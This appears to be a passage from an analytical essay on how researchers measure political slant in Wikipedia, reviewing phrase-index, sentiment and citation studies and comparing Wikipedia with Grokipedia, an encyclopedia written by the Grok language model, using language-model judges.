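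The editor could raise Brandt's average to zero only by cutting the trial or adding eight sentences of praise, and either change would break the due-weight rule. Single words raise the same problem. Johnson and colleagues point out that "dictator" may be biased in one article and accurately reflect the sources in another.

They recommend using sentiment analysis only on carefully matched texts, such as an article and the sources it cites. If the cited sources averaged −0.85 toward Brandt, the article would be 0.05 less negative than its sources, and there would be no grounds for accusing the editor of slant. This comparison fits Wikipedia's own standard, but it can't detect a slant that the sources share.

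### Do the source rules import the press's slant?

If newspapers covered Republicans' trials more thoroughly than Democrats' trials, an editor who followed the due-weight rule would reproduce the imbalance. Johnson and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they distinguish it from bias that editors introduce by choosing some sources over others, because the remedies differ. Editors can correct a poor choice of sources, but they can't cite coverage that no reliable source has published. Wikipedia may also reproduce only part of the press's slant, because partisan bias in American news often takes the form of negative coverage of the other party, and editors have been quick to tone down negative material about politicians.

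Larry Sanger, one of Wikipedia's founders, thinks the rule itself is at fault. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he returns to his January 2002 draft, under which an article could not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". A reader should be unable to tell which side the writers favour. He argues that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so an encyclopedia that chooses its sources first has already taken a side. He grants that no encyclopedia can cover every crank's opinion and that it must limit the range of views somehow, but he objects to where Wikipedia sets the limits. He calls the permitted range "GASP", for globalist, academic, secular and progressive. By his account, editors ignore views outside it or dismiss them as fringe, however many people hold them.

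Not all of Sanger's examples support replacing the rule. In June 2025, Wikipedia's article on the origin of the COVID-19 virus stated that the evidence did not support a laboratory leak. Sanger says that mainstream scientists by then considered a leak highly plausible. If he is right about the scientists, the article broke the existing rule, and the remedy is to enforce it.

Sanger's objection to the article on Donald Trump does require a different rule. The article stated as fact that Trump had made many false and misleading statements, and Sanger replies that neither Trump nor many of his supporters would agree. Under Sanger's rule, a politician could make Wikipedia present a well-documented fact as opinion by denying it. Sanger also lists "Climate change denial" among the articles with the most extreme bias. His rule would suit an article on the carbon tax, but applying it to whether human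 activity is warming the planet raises the same objection as giving each side equal space.

Editors reply that favouring scholarship is part of neutrality. "Academic bias", an essay by editors that Sanger quotes to attack, argues that Wikipedia has, and should have, a pro-academic "bias". The policy states that editors need not present fringe theories as equal in validity to mainstream scholarship. In *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026), Jimmy Wales, the other founder, gives the example that a peer-reviewed medical paper carries more weight on Wikipedia than a tabloid claim. Editors can also point out that they don't trust HuffPost, a left-leaning site, on politics. The reply is persuasive about medicine and climate science, where scholars have evidence that tabloids lack. It is weaker on questions of value, and weaker still where the sources are mostly newspapers.

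Many disputes are about particular outlets. Sanger relays complaints from Jews and Hindus that editors have blacklisted organisations that take their side, including the Anti-Defamation League and the Indian site OpIndia. He says he has not studied the cases closely enough to vouch for the complaints.

In November 2025 Wales told CNN that the article "Gaza genocide", which stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was carrying out a genocide, was one of the worst he had seen in a long time. He proposed that it instead report that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. This angered editors, some of whom had spent a great deal of time weighing the evidence, and one told him to show his homework. According to Wilmot, Wales has no more authority over articles than any other editor. Wales wanted the article to describe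 the dispute, and the editors had tried to weigh the sources; the policy requires both.

### Which news outlets do editors cite?

Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia*, measured the leaning of the outlets that editors cite. They could score 4.9 million (16.6%) of the 29.3 million citations taken from English Wikipedia in May 2020. Most of the rest were to books, journals and other non-news sources.

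Each outlet's score is the average of its Facebook followers' politics, rated −2 for very liberal, −1 for liberal, 0 for moderate, +1 for conservative and +2 for very conservative. An outlet whose followers were 20% very liberal, 35% liberal, 25% moderate, 15% conservative and 5% very conservative would score −0.5. The average citation scored −0.51. The liberal lean appeared in all the broad subject areas, and even in sport.

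To test whether editors cite these outlets because they are more accurate, Yang and Colavizza added reliability ratings, which were available for 10.4% of the citations. Leaning did not rise or fall consistently with reliability. Compared with outlets rated "mostly factual", those rated "mixed" were 0.20 points more liberal and those rated "high" were 0.09 points more liberal, but those rated "very high" were 0.16 points more conservative. Reliability and subject together explained less than 5% of the variation in leaning. This counts against the explanation, but not decisively, because the data include only outlets that editors cited and so can't show whether editors passed over conservative outlets for being unreliable.

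A score of zero on this scale means that an outlet's followers are politically balanced, but the average outlet may not score zero. If the English-language press as a whole scored −0.5, editors who picked news stories at random would produce the same figure. The result therefore shows that the cited outlets have mostly liberal audiences, but not whether the slant comes from the press or from the editors' choices.

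### Do the rules change what editors write?

Wikipedia's editors don't expect every edit to be neutral. They expect neutrality to come from people with different views correcting one another. Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein (2018), in *Mind Your POV*, tested part of this process by studying what happens after an editor tags an article with a warning that its neutrality is in dispute. They used ten lists of words associated with biased writing, including hedges, strongly subjective words and Wikipedia's own "words to watch". For each list, they tracked the share of an article's words that were on it, over up to 40 revisions before the tag and 40 after. To allow for a trend that was already under way, they fitted the equation

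$$w = a + bt + cD + d\,(t \times D)$$

where $w$ is the share of words from the list, $t$ is the time since the start, and $D$ is 0 before the tag and 1 after it. The coefficient $d$ is the change in the slope once the tag is in place.

Across about 1,700 articles, words from nine of the ten lists became less common as the articles were revised. After 40 revisions, strongly subjective words had fallen by 8.7%, positive words by 7.7% and "words to watch" by 5.4%. The exception was factive words such as "regret", which presuppose that what follows is true, perhaps because editors overlook them.

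Pavalanathan and colleagues also examined 4,378 editors before and after someone corrected their writing for neutrality. Afterwards, the editors used words from four of the lists slightly less often. Their use of words from the other six, including "words to watch", didn't change significantly, and discussing the correction with them made almost no difference. A neutral tone therefore seems to depend on later correction by others, so articles that few people edit may keep their loaded wording. However, the study compares articles only with their own past, and counting words can't test whether an article gives each view due weight.

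In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues examined whether Wikipedia articles are better when their editors disagree politically. They scored each editor from −1 to +1 by how much text they had added to articles on American liberalism and on American conservatism, and used the variance of a group's scores to measure how mixed it was. Software graded the articles on Wikipedia's six-step quality scale. More mixed groups produced higher-graded articles on politics, social issues and science, after adjustments for article length, number of edits and editors' experience.

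For political articles, a one-unit rise in the variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19, but one unit is the whole possible range, from a group with identical scores to one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was 0.04, and a rise of that size would multiply the odds by only about 1.12. For social issues and science, a one-unit rise multiplied the odds by about 2.

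The articles' discussion pages suggest how disagreement might help. Mixed groups argued more, but with less abuse and over a narrower range of subjects. They also cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially NPOV and the ban on original research. The rules may therefore give opponents a way to settle arguments that neither could win by stating their own view.

Shi and colleagues caution that people who choose to work with their opponents may differ from those who don't, so assigning editors to mixed groups might not improve articles. Their measure of editors' politics is also rough. Among 28 editors surveyed, it correlated at 0.35 with the party they reported. The software grades quality, not slant, so a well-organised, thoroughly cited article could earn a high grade and still favour one party.

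## Does Wikipedia lean to one side?

The main measurements put English Wikipedia's political content slightly to the left of centre. Greenstein and Zhu counted party phrases in articles on US politics and found a small Democratic lean, which was largest in articles from Wikipedia's earliest years. Rozado measured sentiment toward named people and organisations, and in most groups those on the right got more negative sentiment labels than those on the left. That gap could have several causes besides biased editors, and his study can't separate them.

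### Party phrases in articles on US politics

For their 2012 paper, Greenstein and Zhu searched a January 2011 copy of Wikipedia for "republican" or "democrat". This returned 111,216 articles, and removing those about other countries left 70,668. They scored each article with Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase index, shifted so that an article with no party phrases scores zero. Negative scores indicate a Democratic slant and positive scores a Republican one. They capped the weights of the most extreme phrases, such as "civil rights" and "illegal immigration", so that no single phrase could dominate an article's score.

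The average score was −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.28, across the 28,382 articles (40%) that contained at least one of the 1,000 phrases. Greenstein considers it likely that the other 60% are neutral, which would bring the average for all the articles to about −0.04, but they may have a slant that the index can't detect. Many of the scores are based on few phrases, since only 3.68% of articles contained more than ten.

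In Greenstein and Zhu's breakdown, more articles lean Republican (about 17,900) than Democratic (10,500). The average is still Democratic because the Democratic-leaning articles tend to lean further. About 4,600 of them are more than one standard deviation from zero, compared with 2,800 of the Republican-leaning articles.

Slant varied by subject, averaging −0.16 in articles on civil rights, −0.14 in those on government and +0.06 in those on trade. The averages for abortion, foreign policy and war were all within 0.02 of zero. The civil rights figure is hard to interpret because articles on the subject can hardly avoid the phrase "civil rights", which the index counts as Democratic.

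### Newer articles diluted the lean

The average slant among articles with at least one phrase was −0.53 in 2002, −0.18 in 2003 and −0.07 in 2010. It moved toward zero mainly because newer, less slanted articles came to outnumber the old ones, rather than because editors rewrote slanted articles. Articles created in 2002 started at an average of −0.53 and still averaged −0.29 more than eight years later. Those created from 2004 onwards started between −0.03 and −0.05 and hardly changed. Of the articles that began more than one standard deviation on the Democratic side, about two thirds were still in that range in the latest version, and only 11 had crossed to the opposite extreme.

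Greenstein suggested to Kellogg Insight that the early articles were so slanted because college students, who had fast campus connections, were overrepresented among early contributors. He also said that a group of opinionated Democrats might have arrived first by chance.

Part of the 2002 figure may reflect census data rather than anyone's politics. In late 2002, a computer program added articles on roughly 30,000 American towns and counties to Wikipedia, written from census figures. Their standard text gave the percentage of residents who were African American, and the phrase "African American" gave the *Chicago Defender* its absurd score on the same index. If the sample included many of these articles, they would explain part of the 2002 figure. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to check by recomputing the average without the town and county articles.

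### The comparison with Britannica

A phrase index can score an article as slanted just because of its subject, so a fairer test compares two articles on the same subject. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with their counterparts in the online *Encyclopædia Britannica*, whose articles come from experts and paid editors. Both sets of articles date from June 2012.

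| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Average slant | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Average distance from zero, in either direction | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Articles with a party phrase | 73% | 34% |
| Party phrases per article | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Words per article | 4,113 | 1,778 |
| Slant per thousand words | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Wikipedia was further left on average, but its articles were also more than twice as long. To separate the two, Greenstein and Zhu fitted the equation

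$$\text{slant}_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta W_j + \gamma \ln(\text{length}_{ij})$$

where $\alpha_i$ is whatever slant the subject of pair *i* gives to both articles, and $W_j$ is 1 for Wikipedia and 0 for Britannica. Without the length term, $\beta$ was −0.036. With it, $\beta$ shrank to −0.013, so nearly two thirds of the gap goes with length.

This is probably because short articles often contain no party phrases and score zero by default. Dividing each encyclopedia's average by its share of articles with a party phrase gives a rough average score for those articles. The results are similar, at about −0.08 for Wikipedia and −0.06 for Britannica.

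Per word, Britannica leaned further left than Wikipedia, but this figure deserves less weight than it sometimes gets because dividing by word count makes longer articles look more neutral. The index depends on the mix of phrases, so an article that doubles in length with the same mix keeps the same score, while its score per word halves.

The gap also varied by subject. Among the common subjects, it was largest in articles on government (−0.14 against −0.05), while 438 pairs of articles on American politicians averaged −0.05 in both encyclopedias. On immigration, Wikipedia was slightly to the right of Britannica.

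Greenstein and Zhu tested whether the choice of subjects within an article explained their result. A copy editor found that 638 of the 1,000 phrases had a natural alternative, such as "estate tax" for "death tax", while others, such as "Saddam Hussein", had none. Greenstein and Zhu got similar results using only those 638 phrases. They also got similar results when they left out articles with a party phrase in the title, and when they compared Wikipedia only with articles already in Britannica's 2001 edition, whose writers could not have been reacting to Wikipedia.

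Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a score only about 0.01 closer to zero, and doubling the length with a score about 0.02 further away. At equal length, Wikipedia's articles were 0.023 further from zero than Britannica's, so these estimates suggest that doubling the number of revisions two or three times would close the gap. However, the estimates come from comparing different articles at one point in time, and heavily revised articles may differ in other ways. The 2012 paper followed the same articles over time and found that revision changed them only mildly.

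All these data are at least fourteen years old. They predate the perennial sources list, which editors began in 2018, so they can't show whether that list has moved articles to the left, as its critics believe.

### Sentiment toward people on the left and right

Rozado used a later copy of Wikipedia, from October 2022. He found 3.8 million paragraphs that contained at least one of his terms. GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned 175,205 sentiment labels, including those for his 24 check terms, an average of 106 per term. A second random sample of paragraphs gave similar results.

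| Group | Source of the list or ratings | Side with more positive labels |
|---|---|---|
| US presidents since Jimmy Carter | Public record | Left |
| Senators and representatives, 2021–22 | Wikipedia | Left |
| State governors in 2022 | Wikipedia | Left |
| Supreme Court justices | Wikipedia | Left |
| US journalists | Politico | Left |
| US news organisations | AllSides | Left |
| Leaders of nine Western countries since 2000 | Wikipedia | Left |
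| UK members of Parliament elected in 2019 | Wikipedia | No meaningful difference |
| US think tanks | Wikipedia | No difference |

Rozado calls the overall tendency "mild to moderate" but calls the effect sizes (Cohen's d) for most groups "substantial". Both descriptions can be right, because he computes d from averages for each name, and it can be large even when the raw gap is small. The effect was negligible for UK members of Parliament.

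He also had the model label emotions as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. Right-leaning terms were linked with more anger and disgust, and left-leaning terms with more joy. In most groups, the word embeddings he trained on Wikipedia's text also placed left-leaning names closer to positive words.

Some of the groups are small or hard to divide. Among Western leaders, the Australian prime minister Tony Abbott had the most negative average, and Scott Morrison, a later prime minister from the same conservative party, was roughly tied for the most positive. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased? Perhaps*, a review for Wikipedia's community newspaper, the *Signpost*, Bayer (2024) points out that the UK list includes members of 14 parties, which are hard to split into two sides. He also questions Politico's decision to list Glenn Greenwald and Andrew Sullivan as journalists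 of the left. Sorting mistakes like these would usually shrink a measured gap between the two sides rather than create one.

### Bad news or hostile wording?

A more serious objection is that the labels mix what happened to a person with how the article describes it. Bayer prints all seven labels for the last term in the dataset, the Yankee Institute for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Connecticut. Four are positive, two neutral and one negative, which averages +0.43. None of the passages praises or criticises the institute, so an annotator grading tone would have called all seven neutral. One of the "positive" passages lists a man's career, including five years as the institute's executive director, and the "negative" one reports that a union had clashed with the institute.

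Bayer adds that Rozado seems to have skipped the usual step of comparing the model's labels with those of human experts. Rozado justified using a model by citing evidence that the best ones outperform crowd workers at tasks such as stance detection. His check terms "disease" and "corruption" also came out negative, as expected. But because these words name bad things, the result shows only that the labels follow good and bad content, and they may still miss the tone of the writing.

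Politicians from different parties in the sample could easily have been involved in different events. In January 2021, 147 Republican members of the Congress that Rozado studied voted to reject some electoral votes from the presidential election, and no Democrat did. A factual report of such a vote might well receive a score of −1.

But one event can't explain the whole pattern. The gap also appears among governors, justices, journalists and foreign leaders, so events would have to have been worse for the right in each of those groups. Bayer suggests a cause that could affect several American groups at once. By a common but disputed account, congressional Republicans have moved further from the centre since the 1970s than Democrats have. If politicians far from the centre attract more conflict and criticism, even editors who treated both parties alike would give Republicans worse labels.

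Researchers could test this with voting records. If sentiment falls with distance from the centre in both parties, and the party gap disappears after controlling for that distance, polarisation is the better explanation. The data are available, as Koch and Posztos matched the biographies of 1,022 politicians with their voting records in November 2026. They found that Wikipedia's biographies read as more conservative the more conservatively the politician had voted, with a slope of 0.210 per unit of ideology. They measured which side the author seemed to support, not warmth toward the politician, but the slope suggests that much of what such tools detect is the politician's own record.

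*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* presents a new test and cites Rozado's finding only as background. AllSides counts seven studies and analyses that find a left-wing bias in Wikipedia, but at least two are Rozado's, so the seven are not all independent.

### Should the two sides score the same?

Rozado concludes that Wikipedia isn't fully meeting its neutrality policy. This assumes that a neutral encyclopedia would give both sides the same average sentiment, which the due-weight rule doesn't require. Rozado did not measure the sentiment of the articles' sources. As a comparison from outside politics, Bayer notes that Wikipedia's list of winners of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize, is 97% male because nearly all the winners have been men.

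Counts of mentions are also hard to interpret. In another analysis, summarised by AllSides, Rozado found that English Wikipedia mentions the far right about three times as often as the far left. That might reflect the preoccupations of editors or the press, or the number of far-right parties that have won seats in recent decades.

The line between left and right depends on the country. Bayer notes that eight of Rozado's ten groups are American, while Wikipedia's editors and readers come from all over the English-speaking world. Jimmy Wales made the same point in 2006. He conceded that the editors were probably slightly more liberal than the US population, but called it "preposterous" that neutrality should require matching American demographics. An encyclopedia could be left of center by American standards but centrist by international ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the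 foreign leaders showed the same tilt, though that group is small.

Because of problems like these, Johnson and colleagues would limit sentiment analysis to closely matched texts, such as an article and its cited sources. By this standard, Rozado's study supports a claim about the sentiment of Wikipedia's text but not about how its editors behave.

Researchers studying training data may care more about the sentiment of the text than about what caused it. A model trained on Wikipedia sees the negative sentences about a senator whether they come from an editor's dislike, a newspaper's choice of stories or the senator's criminal conviction. The cause matters when someone wants to fix the problem, because rewording can remove a hostile tone but not the fact that the senator was convicted.

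### The annotator, shared names and angry quotations

GPT-3.5 Turbo had access to the names it was labelling, and other language models rate identical sentences lower when they contain a right-wing name. Smaller models can also be biased. *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models* (2024) found that a Polish sentiment model scored politicians differently by affiliation, and traced the differences to the human labels used to train it. *Analyzing Wikipedia Neutrality Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes a project that scored about seven million Wikipedia articles with several models and found that the choice of model significantly affected how neutral the articles seemed.

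Rozado's embeddings partly address the concern that the annotator is biased, because they involve no annotator and still lean the same way. But embeddings can confuse rare names with disliked ones, and, like the labels, they are affected by bad news. The absence of a gap among UK members of Parliament doesn't rule out annotator bias either. GPT-3.5 presumably had few associations with obscure backbenchers, so an annotator that favoured familiar left-wing names would also have produced little or no gap there. Rozado published the paragraphs and the labels, so anyone could settle the question cheaply by hiding the names, running the paragraphs through a newer model and checking how much of the gap remains.

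Shared names are a smaller problem. "Senator Kennedy" may be the Republican from Louisiana or the late Democrat from Massachusetts, but Rozado argues that such cases are too rare to matter much. They would also tend to shrink the gap he measured. If 40% of the paragraphs matching each name are about unrelated people, a gap of 0.10 is measured as 0.06. This may help to explain the UK result, which Rozado notes could have been affected by non-political people with the same names.

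The last objection is that figures on the right may speak more negatively, so an article that quotes them accurately would contain more negative language. Rozado replies that the evidence that conservatives are more prone to negative emotion is disputed, and that conservatives often report being happier than liberals. He also instructed the model to label the sentiment toward the person, not the sentiment of what the person said.

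The reply about happiness is weak, because surveys of contented voters reveal little about what politicians say in speeches. The instruction is a better defence, but the Yankee Institute labels suggest that the model didn't follow it reliably. The objection is stronger for the emotion results, because a paragraph quoting a furious senator could easily be labelled "anger". Removing quotations and relabelling the remaining text would show how much they affect the results.

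### Other language editions

A lean in English Wikipedia may not appear in other languages. Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and Johnson and colleagues explain that each has its own editors, enforces its own version of the neutrality rule and depends on the sources available in its language. Editors in different languages also write about the same subject largely independently. Bayer cites research on coverage of German and French members of parliament that found a tilt in the other direction, a small to medium bias against the centre-left, with partisan contributors as a plausible cause.

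National disputes can produce larger differences than party politics. Bayer's column also describes a comparison of the Korean, Chinese and English articles on Balhae, an ancient kingdom whose heritage South Korea and China dispute. The English article describes a multi-ethnic kingdom without stressing any one people, and acknowledges the dispute over its origins more openly than the other two.

Comparing sentiment across Wikipedia's language editions is harder than comparing two English texts, because a politician's name affects models' sentiment labels more in some languages than in others. A politician might therefore seem to be treated more harshly in French than in Chinese only because the model labels the two languages differently. Researchers would need human labels in each language to rule this out.

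### How to separate the editors' slant from their sources'

Comparing Wikipedia articles with their cited sources can't detect slant in the choice of sources, and that choice may not be even-handed. AllSides reports that Wikipedia editors rate 22 of the 29 right-leaning outlets it checked as "generally unreliable" or worse, and 84% of the outlets it places on the left as "generally reliable". These figures don't show whether the outlets deserve their ratings.

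Some outsiders also distrust guidance on studying Wikipedia from the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it. In *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025), published by the University of Technology Sydney, a former member of the foundation's advisory board objected that a draft the foundation circulated told researchers what to study and how to interpret their results. The final version, by Johnson and colleagues, leaves open which sources to use for comparison.

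A study could answer both concerns by measuring the same politicians in three bodies of text: Wikipedia, the sources its articles cite, and a broad sample of all the reliable coverage that editors could have cited. Call the left-right gap in sentiment $G_W$ in Wikipedia, $G_C$ in the cited sources and $G_R$ in all reliable coverage. Then

$$G_W = (G_W - G_C) + (G_C - G_R) + G_R$$

The term $G_W - G_C$ is what editors add when they write, by their wording or by the facts they take from a source. The term $G_C - G_R$ comes from their choice of sources, and $G_R$ is already in the coverage. With invented figures:

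| Text | Left-wing politicians | Right-wing politicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | +0.05 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Sources the articles cite | +0.03 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| All reliable coverage | +0.02 | −0.07 | 0.09 |

Here the writing adds 0.02, the choice of sources adds 0.04, and the remaining 0.09 existed before any editing. It could come from slant in the press or from a real difference in events. Matching politicians by what happened to them, such as Republicans and Democrats charged with similar offences, would help to separate the two.

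The hardest decision is what counts as reliable coverage, since people disagree about exactly that. Researchers could run the study twice, once with the outlets that Wikipedia's editors accept and once with a list that also includes the major outlets they reject. If the slant due to the choice of sources is small with the first list and large with the second, readers will at least know that the answer depends on whether they trust the editors' ratings.

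The annotators should work with names hidden and answer separate questions about tone and events, and people from both parties should label a random subset by hand. Sentiment labels would still miss what an article leaves out. To measure omissions, researchers could list damaging events that at least five of the chosen outlets reported, then use Wikipedia's public revision histories to check how many were added to each politician's article within a year. Inclusion rates of 80% for one party and 60% for the other would be good evidence of slant by omission, provided the events were about equally serious.

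The study would need about 4,800 matched passages for each party to estimate the effect of the writing to within ±0.02, assuming the difference between a passage's label and its source's label has a standard deviation of 0.5. Even then, an effect as small as the 0.02 in the table would be barely detectable.

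## How does an encyclopedia written by a language model compare?

On October 27, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that its language model, Grok, writes and edits. Musk had called Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda", and xAI presented Grokipedia as a more neutral alternative. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that the site launched with roughly 885,000 articles and had over six million by August 2026.

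The two encyclopedias cover many of the same people, which makes them useful to compare. If one biography of a senator is harsher than the other, the difference must come from the choice of facts and words, not from what the senator did. But the comparison doesn't show which biography is closer to neutral, and both could lean the same way.

Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia through a form, but Grok decides whether to make them. By February 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Wikipedia relies on editors with different views to correct one another, whereas a slant in Grok could affect every article it writes.

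Grokipedia's text also reaches people who never visit the site. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. Future models may also train on Grokipedia, since its pages are on the public web.

### Copied articles, rewritten articles and their sources

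Much of Grokipedia started as Wikipedia text, so any slant in the copied passages carries over. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of the first version and found that 56% of its articles carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were also copies, including one about an Indian power station that reproduced the Wikipedia article's mistake, "Commissioned on 1996".

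Grok rewrote controversial subjects more often than others. Of the articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles. xAI has not disclosed how Grok writes the articles. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) infer in *LLMpedia* that Grok looks up sources, partly because one published article still contained text from its use of internal tools. In another article, Grok confused a politician with a basketball player.

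Grokipedia's sources are less reliable on average than Wikipedia's. Among the articles without the notice, 11.7% cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia would be expected to do better by its own list, but outside experts also rated its sources higher. Sites with a score of at least 0.6 out of 1 received 21.3% of Grokipedia's citations and 27.4% of Wikipedia's, though most citations in both went to sites without a rating. Grokipedia also sometimes cites Grok itself. For example, its article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites a conversation in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

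There is some evidence that Grokipedia's news sources lean right. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared articles from the two encyclopedias, and the study had grown to 17,790 pairs of heavily edited articles when a journal published it in 2026. Trinity College Dublin, one of the two universities behind the study, presents it as evidence of this lean. Since the outlets that Wikipedia cites have mostly liberal audiences, a shift to the right could make the mix of sources more balanced or tilt it to the right. Grokipedia's articles also have fewer references per 1,000 words than Wikipedia's, according to Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*, but Triedman and Mantzarlis found that they cite about twice as many sources in total because they are much longer.

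The framing of articles differed less, at least in the introductions. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark the sentences that praised the subject and those that focused on controversy. Pages with more praise on Wikipedia tended to have more on Grokipedia too, with rank correlations of 0.47 for US politics and 0.65 for geopolitics. The exceptions were mostly in US politics, where Grokipedia's introductions had more praise and less controversy than Wikipedia's for several figures on the right, including Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth.

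Triedman and Mantzarlis studied version 0.1 of Grokipedia, as did Hadad and colleagues, and it has changed considerably since. Version 0.2 followed in November 2025, and DiResta and Robertson found signs of a mass rewrite on March 14, 2026. The articles appear to have stayed unchanged from late April until September, when Grok began checking pages and processing readers' suggestions again, as CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported. Version 0.3 came out at the end of September.

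### Four judges and 1,394 politicians

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, July 2026) compares articles on 1,394 members of government from 145 countries. It uses articles collected in March 2026, after the rewrite. By then, the average Grokipedia article on these politicians had shrunk from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500.

Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 each rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The table shows how often each model chose 0.

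| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Average | 61.0% | 70.3% |

On average, the judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, more often in favor of the politician than against. All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia.

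The judges differed widely in strictness. Across both encyclopedias, Claude rated 25% of articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. Claude strongly affects the averages, and without it the shares of biased articles would be about 24% for Grokipedia and 18% for Wikipedia. The finding that Grokipedia is less neutral is more reliable than either percentage, because it doesn't depend on how strict a judge is.

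Vlahos and colleagues argue that because Grok itself found more bias in Grokipedia, the bias must be in the articles and not in the judges. Grok's ratings do make it less likely that rival models were simply biased against Grok's writing. But all four judges could share a bias, and Vlahos and colleagues didn't compare the models' ratings with human ratings.

Another concern is that the prompt's definition of neutrality came largely from Wikipedia's own policy. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the labels stayed the same, which shows that the wording of the prompt mattered little. However, the judges may still have learned what neutral writing looks like from Wikipedia.

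### Which politicians each encyclopedia favours

To find out who benefits, Vlahos and colleagues used scores that political experts had given each politician's party on nine dimensions, such as economic policy and LGBT equality. Having a language model place the politicians could have built the judges' own biases into the categories. For each encyclopedia, they fitted the equation

$$Y_{im} = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{9} \beta_k x_{ik} + \gamma_m$$

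where $Y_{im}$ is judge *m*'s rating of the article on politician *i*, and $x_{ik}$ is the position of the politician's party on dimension *k*, measured in standard deviations from the average. The term $\gamma_m$ allows for some judges giving higher ratings than others. Each $\beta_k$ is the change in rating that goes with one standard deviation on that dimension when the other eight stay the same.

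| Position of the politician's party | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Economically right-wing | +0.221 | −0.005* |
| Committed to democratic pluralism | +0.119 | +0.038* |
| Supports LGBT equality | −0.095 | +0.077 |
| Avoids populist rhetoric | −0.066 | −0.025* |
| Supports women's equality at work | −0.050 | +0.005* |
| Opposes claims of cultural superiority | −0.047 | −0.024* |
| Open to immigration | +0.026* | +0.036 |

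\* Not statistically significant. The other two dimensions, secularism and avoiding the exchange of favours for votes, were not significant for either encyclopedia.

Grokipedia favours politicians from economically right-wing parties and is less favourable to those from socially liberal parties. Wikipedia modestly favours politicians whose parties support LGBT equality and immigration, but shows no economic lean.

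Much of Grokipedia's economic lean seems to be extra praise for the right rather than hostility towards the left. Averaged over the four judges, the equation predicts a rating of about +0.19 on Grokipedia and +0.03 on Wikipedia for a politician with average scores on every dimension. On Grokipedia, the rating rises to about +0.42 if the party is one standard deviation further to the economic right, and falls to −0.03 if it is the same distance to the left. The average for the left is therefore close to neutral, although it could include both flattering and critical articles.

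The judges could see the politicians' names, and models tend to rate identical text lower when it carries a right-wing politician's name. If a name has the same effect on both articles, the effect cancels when the two encyclopedias are compared. It doesn't cancel when politicians are compared within one encyclopedia, so it might explain some of Wikipedia's small lean toward social liberals. A judge could also wrongly rate a fair account of a free-market politician as praise. That error would skew the comparison between encyclopedias if one gave more such accounts than the other.

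### American politicians, sentence by sentence

Koch and Posztos compared biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to members of the current Congress. They downloaded the articles on November 8, 2026, and had taken a snapshot of 1,162 of them in February. They used an entailment classifier to score each biography's lean, which is its average conservative support minus its average liberal support.

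In the example sentence, Grokipedia adds "A longstanding pro-life advocate" to Wikipedia's report that Mike DeWine signed an abortion ban. This is an extreme case. Averaged over the whole biography, DeWine's lean was 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia in February, close to the averages for all Republicans (0.053 and 0.180).

In February, 89% of the Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and the average shift across the party was 0.126 to the right. For Democrats, the share was 53% and the average shift was only 0.001. The average shifts for the same people in November were almost identical, at 0.125 and 0.000, so the pattern persisted through the March rewrite.

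The politicians' ideology largely explains why the parties differ. For the 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, Koch and Posztos used a standard score based on those votes, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). Lean rises by 0.437 per unit of ideology on Grokipedia and by 0.210 on Wikipedia, so it is about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Subtracting one fitted line from the other gives the shift between the two encyclopedias:

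$$\text{shift} = 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{ideology}$$

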